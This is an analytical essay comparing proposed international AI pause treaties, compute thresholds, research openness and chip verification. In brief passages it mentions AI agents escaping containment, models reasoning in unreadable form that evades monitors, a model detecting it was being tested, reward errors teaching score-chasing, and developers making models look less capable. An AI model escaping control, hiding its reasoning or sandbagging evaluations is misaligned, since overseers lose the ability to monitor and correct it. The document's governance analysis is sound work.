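A government would want this treaty only if it believed that alignment is unlikely to be ready in time and that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. It would also have to believe that existing models are safe to leave running, which is less plausible now than it was in 2025. That year, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference alone. They warned that once an AI could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control inference, which requires more invasive measures. METR now attributes most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. A government adopting the draft today would probably need to limit what existing models may work on, as well as the training of new ones.

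### A conditional treaty run by safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow very large training runs but require audits when a compute threshold is crossed. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and its corporate governance. These complement each other because testing a model does not reveal whether a spy could steal it or whether the company's executives would act on a bad result.

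An international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Many of the bodies needed already exist. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. But the list does not include China, the second AI power. The United States would also have to let a body with foreign members stop an American company's training run, the sort of arrangement Trump rejected in September.

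This treaty has no fixed period of restraint. A pause would follow from an audit, and years might go by without a pause. Governments that are unsure how dangerous frontier AI is would find this treaty the easiest of the four to sign, because they would not have to agree in advance that the next model is dangerous.

It does require them to assume that auditors can recognise danger, and the review by Scholefield and colleagues gives good reasons to doubt this. Nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score a lot, and Britain's institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

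Even a reliable score can be hard to interpret. The review cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with AI's help. Such a trial takes time, and the developer would presumably want to keep training in the meantime.

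Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide affirmative evidence that a training run is safe, so an inconclusive audit would stop the run. People who expect the first serious failure to be unrecoverable will not accept a treaty that lets a run continue after an inconclusive audit, because the auditors would have no chance to learn from a mistake.

### Plan A: a slowdown with open research

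The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is also a year-by-year story, but in it the American government makes good decisions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

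According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, also describes an earlier halt to large-scale AI research, lasting about six months in 2029. In the six years between the deal and the main pause, companies continue to train better models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together, and AI is well beyond today's level by the time the pause begins.

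Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that China might agree because it has similar worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Other countries would have little say in the rules, but in return for following them they would get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Rodriguez and Cox point out that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown.

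The United States and China would jointly decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to allow and which lines of research are worth the risk. They would also control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into licensed data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of the chips and assumes the other side has hidden the rest.

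Some data centres would only run approved models. Others would do research and training, and almost all of their work would be public, including code, experiments and training runs. Anyone could buy computing time there and study the newest models. Only the models' parameters and some other sensitive data would stay secret, protected by a limit of about one megabyte per second on all data leaving the site.

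At that speed, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days and stealing a 630-terabyte model would take 20 years, so the limit protects very large models far better than small ones. A thief would also have to disguise the data, since every outgoing byte goes into a public database.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to go slower, and the biggest is that deals break down. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted a few decades between them, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran broke down much faster. The hidden 1.5% of chips could produce something dangerous after a decade or more, and better technology would gradually make cheating easier. The world also faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help to prevent.

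MIRI's team therefore plans for a long halt because alignment may be hard, and the AI Futures Project plans for a shorter one because treaties are fragile. *Agreements Have a Clock* identifies another problem with long pauses. Compute keeps growing even when both sides comply, so the later a party breaks the deal, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. Suppose a breakout would take ten months with the chips a country has when the pause begins. If its stock of chips doubles every year, a breakout five years into the pause would take less than ten days.

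Plan A depends on a technical assumption that MIRI's team rejects. During the pause, enormous numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts would work on alignment while guards, restricted networks and other AIs kept them contained. The safety case rests mainly on this control, so the AIs would not have to be aligned. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such control would fail against a superintelligence but expects it to hold at this lower level. Scher and colleagues think that early AGIs may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that nobody could be confident enough in their alignment or control to risk so much on it. The escape of OpenAI's agents is some evidence for their view, although Plan A's data centres would be much better guarded.

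The two groups also disagree about whether the ceiling should limit compute or capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Plan A's auditors could check models during training and halt training when a model came close to the ceiling. This works only if capabilities grow smoothly enough that a model doesn't jump past the ceiling between two checks.

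A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would survive a deal like this. The commenter argued that leaders who believe superintelligence is coming and dangerous will probably take over the companies, while leaders who don't believe it have no reason to make the deal. This argument is too simple, because governments leave plenty of dangerous industries in private hands under licence. But it is a fair challenge to a plan in which companies keep developing frontier AI for another decade.

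### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a pause built into chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus magazine. Under the plan, factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available.

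This is possible because training requires operations that inference does not. A chip only has to read a model's parameters to answer a question, but to train the model it also has to work out how each parameter should change and store the new value. A chip with the parameters built permanently into its circuits cannot do that. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, a card from the Toronto startup Taalas with a small Meta language model etched into the silicon. Taalas reports that the card produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. The chip has a little rewritable memory for adjustments trained elsewhere, so even a hardwired model is not completely fixed.

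Today a chip like this is a poor investment, because a better model soon replaces the one inside it. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, expect a pause to remove that problem. A pause might also create a lobby for continuing it, since companies that had bought billions of dollars' worth of these chips would lose money if new models arrived.

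Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday calls the proposal a template that states could adapt. The Netherlands and Germany would matter more than in most AI treaties, because the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines and depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. The English version of the op-ed, in Mint, leaves open who would approve the models that run on the new chips. It suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects.

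The pause would last about ten years, or longer if training methods improve slowly. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. After a decade, getting the same result in the same time would take two chips if the compute needed fell threefold each year, but about 1,700 if it fell by a factor of 1.5 each year. Improvement would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need training chips for their experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The op-ed proposes no restrictions on research to slow it further.

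On the other hand, the design deals well with the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* raises. The world's stock of chips could keep growing without bringing a breakout closer, because the new chips could not train anything.

It also requires fewer assumptions about superintelligence than MIRI's halt. Eichengreen and colleagues base their case on disruption to society and national security, so a government worried about jobs or cyberattacks could support the pause without thinking that AI might kill everyone. But it would have to accept today's models running more cheaply and in far greater numbers. Inference-only chips would prevent those models from training successors, but the models could still look for better algorithms, which a cheat could run on training chips it had kept.

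The op-ed mentions other weaknesses. States would need a nearly complete count of existing chips, and the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Policymakers might also run out of patience.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who joins | What it limits | Who decides | How long | What its supporters must believe about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
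| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | The US and China first, then as many states as possible | Training compute, chip clusters and research | Executive Council of the US and China, by consensus | Possibly decades | Alignment will not be ready soon, and existing models are safe to run |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Most easily, countries with safety institutes | Large training runs that fail an audit | International network of safety institutes | No set term | Auditors can recognise unacceptable risk in time |
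| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The US and China, with others as near-observers | Capabilities, chips and the pace of algorithmic progress | The US and Chinese governments jointly | About 2029 to 2040 | People can control expert-level AIs and use them to solve alignment |
| Hardwired pause (Nautilus) | The US and China, preferably with others | Production and use of training-capable chips | Open to negotiation | About ten years | Progress needs huge numbers of training chips, and approved models are safe to run |

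The conditional treaty differs most from the others because it could be in force for years without delaying any model, while the other three would slow development from the start. It could also be adopted first. If a network of institutes were already auditing large training runs, a later halt would have trained inspectors and a record of who was training what.

### Restricting research or publishing it

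MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project both want a deal between the United States and China, with inspectors watching nearly all large concentrations of AI chips. Both also fear that better algorithms would let a small secret project succeed. But MIRI's team would forbid much of the research that produces such algorithms, while the AI Futures Project would publish almost all of it.

The AI Futures Project argues for openness mainly because it would lead to better decisions. If research is secret, a few officials have to judge whether a model is safe, and the only experts who have seen the evidence work for the regulated companies. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report are a small example. If the research is public, academics, rival companies and courts can all look for mistakes in a safety case. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* calls openness the "beating heart" of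 Plan A. Openness would also let many more people do alignment research on the newest models.

Openness would also change what companies want to discover. Many current models reason in readable text, which helps monitors notice bad intentions. A company might get better results by letting its model reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, and each company has a motive to try because its rivals may be trying too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that publication would remove this motive, because any company that switched would lose the safety benefit while its competitors would see the new method immediately.

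An obvious objection is that nobody can take back a published algorithm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery in a public data centre would reach every hidden project at once. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, which at least gives warning.

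The AI Futures Project accepts that secrets would leak and has made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders. It estimates about 67% with total transparency, and 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary but could go home, because people remember what they have learned. The figure would fall to 14% only if researchers and auditors stayed inside and could send nothing out. The group stresses that it has no security expertise and would welcome better estimates.

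These guesses allow a crude comparison. Suppose that a secret project has 1.5% of the chips, makes no discoveries of its own and benefits only from leaks. If legal research makes training $g$ times as efficient each year and a share $f$ of that progress leaks, counted on a logarithmic scale, the project can match what all the chips could do at the start of the deal after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.015)}{f\,\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

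| Research rules | Share that leaks | Years if efficiency triples annually | Years if it grows 1.5 times annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 6 | 15 |
| Security boundary, researchers may leave | 47% | 8 | 22 |
| Sealed site | 14% | 27 | 74 |

These figures show that openness depends heavily on slow progress. If efficiency triples every year, a secret project matches the computing capacity of 2029 in about 2035, just as Plan A's main pause begins. If efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the project doesn't catch up until after 2040, even with total transparency. These dates are not forecasts, because matching the computing capacity of 2029 is not the same as building superintelligence.

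The AI Futures Project knows this, and its main protection against leaks is to stop companies from developing many new algorithms, both through direct regulation and by making new algorithms less profitable. Both groups therefore want to slow algorithmic progress, but they disagree over whether governments can do that while leaving research legal and open. MIRI's team would not rely on that approach. Their own method would be hard to enforce, because governments would have to keep track of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

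The AI Futures Project prefers openness because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. This is reasonable if a secret project would need a decade, since officials will make many decisions in that time, but much less so if one published discovery could shorten the decade to a year or two. Regulators could delay the publication of new methods for a few months and block the most dangerous ones, but the researchers who found them would still know how they worked.

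## Setting the limit and changing it later

Most draft pause treaties limit training compute rather than capability, because compute can be counted before a model exists. Capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained, so they come too late for anyone who thinks the training run itself could produce something dangerous.

A developer can estimate the compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it will learn from. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about

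$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.7\times10^{12} \approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Inspectors can roughly check from outside whether a developer is keeping to the limit, because large training runs need many specialised chips. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed, a realistic rate for training, performs about $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second. To finish a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 of them, enough to fill a large data centre. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in the same time needs only about 325 chips, worth roughly \$10 million at 2025 prices. A lower limit is safer, but it also forbids smaller runs, which are easier to hide because they need fewer chips.

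### MIRI's thresholds and the 16-chip cluster

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. They chose low figures because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Some of the better open models of 2025 are just above the limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

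*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts the ban at $10^{24}$. Scholefield and colleagues give that treaty's cap as $10^{21}$, but in Miotti's text this figure is a lower "Danger Threshold" above which developers must follow safety rules.

The definition of a single term can also undo a limit. Miotti's text defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the cap, read literally, would miss nearly all of that arithmetic. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

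The second part of MIRI's limit concerns hardware. It requires covered chip clusters to be in monitored facilities. A covered cluster is any set of connected AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or 15,840 trillion operations a second. Chips count as connected if they sit in the same place, exchange more than 25 gigabits a second or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building are a covered cluster, apparently even if they belong to three different companies. A gaming café with fifty Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards might be one too, although the draft leaves the exact list of chips to an annex.

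Running at 40% of its top speed, the largest unmonitored cluster would finish a prohibited run in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.4 \times 1.584\times10^{16}} \approx 1.6\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5\ \text{years}.$$

Five years is a comfortable margin, though 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve it. But the same cluster reaches the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in about 18 days, so its owner could do a run that legally needs approval without using any hardware that inspectors watch. The cluster rule therefore helps enforce the prohibition much more than it helps with monitoring.

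### How a fixed limit loosens

Algorithmic progress makes each of these numbers more permissive every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single capability scale, $C$. They then separated the effect of training compute, $F$, from the effect of better methods, $b$:

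$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave them $k \approx 0.168$. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

If that continues, a fixed budget will achieve in three years what a budget $6^3 = 216$ times larger would achieve today. The parties would have to cut the limit by the same factor to hold capability steady. Other estimates of the rate are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an estimate of about threefold a year, from a study of open models, and a 2025 guess by Amodei of about fourfold.

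| Efficiency gain per year | What a fixed budget is worth after three years | Where a $10^{24}$ limit would have to be by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times as much | $1.3\times10^{23}$ |
| 3 times | 27 times as much | $3.7\times10^{22}$ |
| 4 times | 64 times as much | $1.6\times10^{22}$ |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | $4.6\times10^{21}$ |

At the sixfold rate, the prohibited level would within three years have to fall to less than half of what MIRI's draft now lets anyone train without permission. An unmonitored 16-chip cluster could do a run at that lowered level in under nine days. Miotti's 2023 draft and MIRI's 2025 draft both chose $10^{24}$, but at the sixfold rate that limit allowed 36 times as much effective compute in 2025 as in 2023.

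The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had usable data on only three families of models, and their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. They also assumed that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which is probably wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, a treaty that holds everyone to small runs also slows the rate at which better methods weaken its limit.

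In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) also found that training has become more efficient. They trained small models, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Even a twofold annual gain would loosen a fixed limit eightfold in three years, so the parties would need a way to lower it.

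### Why restrict research as well

The alternative to chasing efficiency gains downwards is to slow them, which is why MIRI's team would restrict research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of where the gains come from. Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas, and computing power tests them. The speed of progress is proportional to

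$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experimental compute})^{0.45}.$$

If a treaty cuts experimental compute to a tenth but does not restrict research labour, progress slows to about 35% of its previous speed, and a limit that would have loosened 216-fold in three years loosens about sevenfold. If the treaty also cuts research labour to a tenth, the limit loosens by a factor of only 1.7. But if the treaty cuts only compute and AI systems multiply research labour by ten, progress is about 26% faster than before the treaty. Limits on chips alone could therefore fail if existing models become good researchers.

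Tadepalli uses the same model but favours limits on the compute companies use for research. Inspectors could enforce such limits more easily than a ban on ideas. If researchers need experiments more than the model assumes, the limits would also work better than it implies, because extra AI labour could not make up for missing chips.

A research ban would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms. Most of the improvement that Patel and Han measured came from data. People who collect and filter text may not think of themselves as AI researchers, but MIRI's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data.

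### What Anthropic's figures do to a compute limit

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

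California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to identify frontier models. Outsiders had guessed that leading models used much more compute. Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put them at roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks may be right about other companies, but negotiators who relied on his estimate could have agreed to a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, thinking it was strict, when it would have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

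MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP leaves more room for error, though perhaps not for long. Suppose training a current frontier model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the compute needed to match it falls sixfold a year. Developers could then train an equally capable model under the limit after about 2.6 years. If the current model took only $10^{25}$ FLOP, they could do it after about 1.3 years. Anthropic has not published exact figures, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

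IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold in national law to $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers, but McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. A tenfold cut would offset only about 1.3 years of progress at sixfold a year.

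Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. A treaty that caps only the size of single training runs misses much of this use. Limiting how many chips a developer can use for anything except approved inference would cover more of it.

Drafters would also have to decide which compute counts toward a training run. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the compute that produced those outputs is not part of the small model's own training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because this uncounted compute would have distorted it. If a treaty didn't count it either, a developer could use an approved model to write better training data for a new model and stay below the limit.

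### Limiting capability instead

If anyone could measure capability well enough, a limit on it would not loosen as methods improved. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the idea as a series of common limits. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

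Loss has a practical advantage, because developers can measure it before the reinforcement learning that follows. But that also means it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index that, like Ho and colleagues' scale, combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
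|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no comparable acceleration in capability scores.

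Comparing companies is harder still. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the score depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's latest released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but the companies measured them on different data, so an inspector can learn nothing from the gap. States would need a common test text and scoring method.

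They would also have to deal with developers who cheat by making their models look less capable than they are to stay under the ceiling. Testers usually guard against the opposite, because developers normally want high scores. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to raise a model's measured loss without weakening the finished product, such as changing how fast the model learns near the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this.

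Kaplan also worries that if a treaty limited only pretraining, companies would compensate with more reinforcement learning. Mistakes in how developers reward a model at that stage can teach it to chase scores or misbehave. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining also did better on automated tests for misalignment, with scores ranging from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the strongest (lower is better). This is weak evidence, because the strongest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. A compute limit that covers both stages, as MIRI's does, at least gives developers less reason to shift toward reinforcement learning.

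Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to game, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. That is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't apply well to a defence ministry, which has no customers to lose and could give inspectors a weakened copy of its model.

An honest developer could get around an index too. Ho and colleagues reduce each model to one number, but in their data Claude models did better at coding than that number predicted and worse on a test involving images. If the treaty capped the overall number, a developer could stay under the cap with a system that was excellent at AI research and bad at geography. The parties would also have to negotiate which tests to include, because splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight in the index.

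Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no existing scale measures capability in equal units, the way degrees measure temperature. A ceiling doesn't need equal units, since it only requires putting models in the right order. But a schedule that let capability rise by five points a year would need them, because otherwise nobody would know whether the fifth yearly increase was larger than the first.

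Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models now do so well on many benchmarks that the scores no longer show what a model can't do, which is the information a ceiling depends on. Compute is therefore still the best basis for deciding whether a training run may start, with loss as a check during training and capability tests before anyone uses the model. Kaplan proposes a similar mix of measures, with outside evaluators inside the companies.

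### Who may change the number

Whatever the parties measure, they will need to change the limit, and the procedure for changing it determines how quickly they can act and which states have agreed to the result. Under Miotti's draft, it would be uncertain whether anyone could lower the limit on the day the treaty took effect. The parties would review the limit at their yearly meeting, but the power to adjust it would belong to an agency they had only promised to negotiate, and the articles on revising the limit contain no voting rule.

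A small council is the fastest way to change the limit. In MIRI's draft, the two governments on the Executive Council could act within weeks if they agreed, though either could block a cut. By joining, every other member would accept limits that it has no vote on.

At the other extreme, the parties can amend the treaty and have each state ratify the change, usually through its parliament. This protects consent best, because no state is bound by a limit it hasn't approved. But ratification is slow, and an amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. A pause treaty could therefore end up with two limits, and the most ambitious developers could go as far as the looser one allowed.

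The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the timetable for chemicals it already controls without new ratification. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it.

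Governments used this procedure to tighten the limits on CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The original protocol would only have halved their use by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required developed countries to phase them out completely by 1996. But the procedure does not cover new groups of chemicals, so the parties needed the Kigali Amendment to add HFCs, which warm the climate. They adopted it in October 2016, it took effect in January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

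A pause treaty could divide its contents in the same way. The parties could adjust the FLOP limits and the size at which a cluster is covered by vote, but they would need an amendment to add a new kind of restriction, such as one on inference. They might also require a larger majority to raise a limit than to lower one.

| Procedure | Time to take effect | How far a fixed limit loosens meanwhile, at sixfold a year | Whom the change binds |
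|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Perhaps a month | 1.2 times | All members, including those without a seat |
| Adjustment on the Montreal model | About a year from proposal | 6 times | All parties, including any that lost the vote |
| Amendment with ratification | About 2.2 years for Kigali | About 50 times | Only states that ratify |

Even under the Montreal procedure, which is quick for a treaty with nearly 200 parties, each cut would take effect about a year late. Deadlock is worse. A limit that stays the same in law keeps loosening in practice, so states that want a looser limit only have to block a decision.

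The parties could reverse this by writing into the original treaty a limit that drops every year unless they vote otherwise. States would consent to the whole schedule when they ratified. The rate is hard to choose, however. If the limit falls sixfold a year and efficiency only triples, after three years the limit is eight times stricter than the parties intended. If the limit falls threefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, it is eight times looser after the same period.

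Expert panels, like the scientific panels that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, could correct the rate. They would need data on training compute that AI companies usually keep secret. Once the limit applied, the panels would also have no new large training runs to study, and small runs may understate the benefit of better methods in large ones.

An automatic alarm may be reliable enough to trigger an emergency meeting, but it would be too unreliable to change the limit by itself. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of cases where nothing had changed.

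## Checking that states comply

In an assurance dilemma, two rivals both want a deal but refuse it because neither can tell whether the other would keep its word. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* gives the example of Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

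Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks. Each state declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check that the chips did the declared work, that the treaty allows this work, that the chips did no other work, and that the state has no undeclared clusters. A state that wants to cheat can choose which check to evade, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at each of the first three checks but find only 30% of hidden clusters, a government that cheats by hiding a cluster runs about a 30% risk of discovery. Raising the other three detection rates to 99% would hardly change that risk.

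In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume a government is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years. But if algorithmic progress makes training six times as efficient each year, it would cancel out a hundredfold slowdown in about two and a half years. Weaker checks can still work well together, since three independent checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight.

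### Counting the chips

Verification begins with each government listing its AI chips, their owners and the data centres that hold them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use, but they judged that governments could set up such a registry within a year.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can easily show what it has but can hardly prove that it has nothing else. The registry still gives inspectors specific claims to test, and it limits how many chips could be missing. If factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors have found 9.85 million, a secret project can have at most 150,000.

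A registry of AI chips would also show rivals where the chips are, which armed forces that rely on them will not want. But Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so governments have accepted similar exposure before.

New chips are much easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and include it in random checks until its owner destroys it. This would show whether chips were going missing, but it would also reveal how many each country was buying. These methods exist, but nobody uses them to track AI chips under an international agreement.

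Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly split one training run across several small sites, and a lost chip is hard to find because it looks like any other computer equipment from a distance.

States would also use their national technical means. Satellites can spot construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, or sometimes even from a factory. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and use informants. States can already do all this without anyone's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring.

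International inspectors depend on national intelligence work. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national agencies. Smaller members of a pause treaty could likewise count on the United States and China to watch each other. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can give reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship, whereas a chip's calculations cannot be seen from outside the building.

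### Inside the data centre

On-site inspectors could count chips, check their serial numbers, install cameras and watch the exits. During construction, they could check the building for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear sites. The equipment is ordinary, but inspectors lack permission to enter, and granting it raises constitutional questions in some countries when the premises are private. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

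Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned about his regime's security would help foreign powers attack it. Nuclear inspectors therefore work with an escort from the host country.

The right interval between inspections depends on how long a state would need to break out. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that this time could shrink from months to days if countries keep adding chips during a pause. A yearly inspection would then be useless, and cameras and guarded exits would have to operate all the time.

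AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors, staff interviews and AI review of company records would already be enough to make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. This is persuasive for companies with known data centres. The harder problem is detecting a run by a government in a data centre that nobody else knows about.

Uppsala University (2026) proposes creating a new organisation to employ the inspectors, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), rather than giving the IAEA extra duties. It warns that the OPCW loses expertise because staff can stay for only seven years. The OPCW's 1997 inspection rules still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its rules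 often, and would need staff with the expertise to do so.

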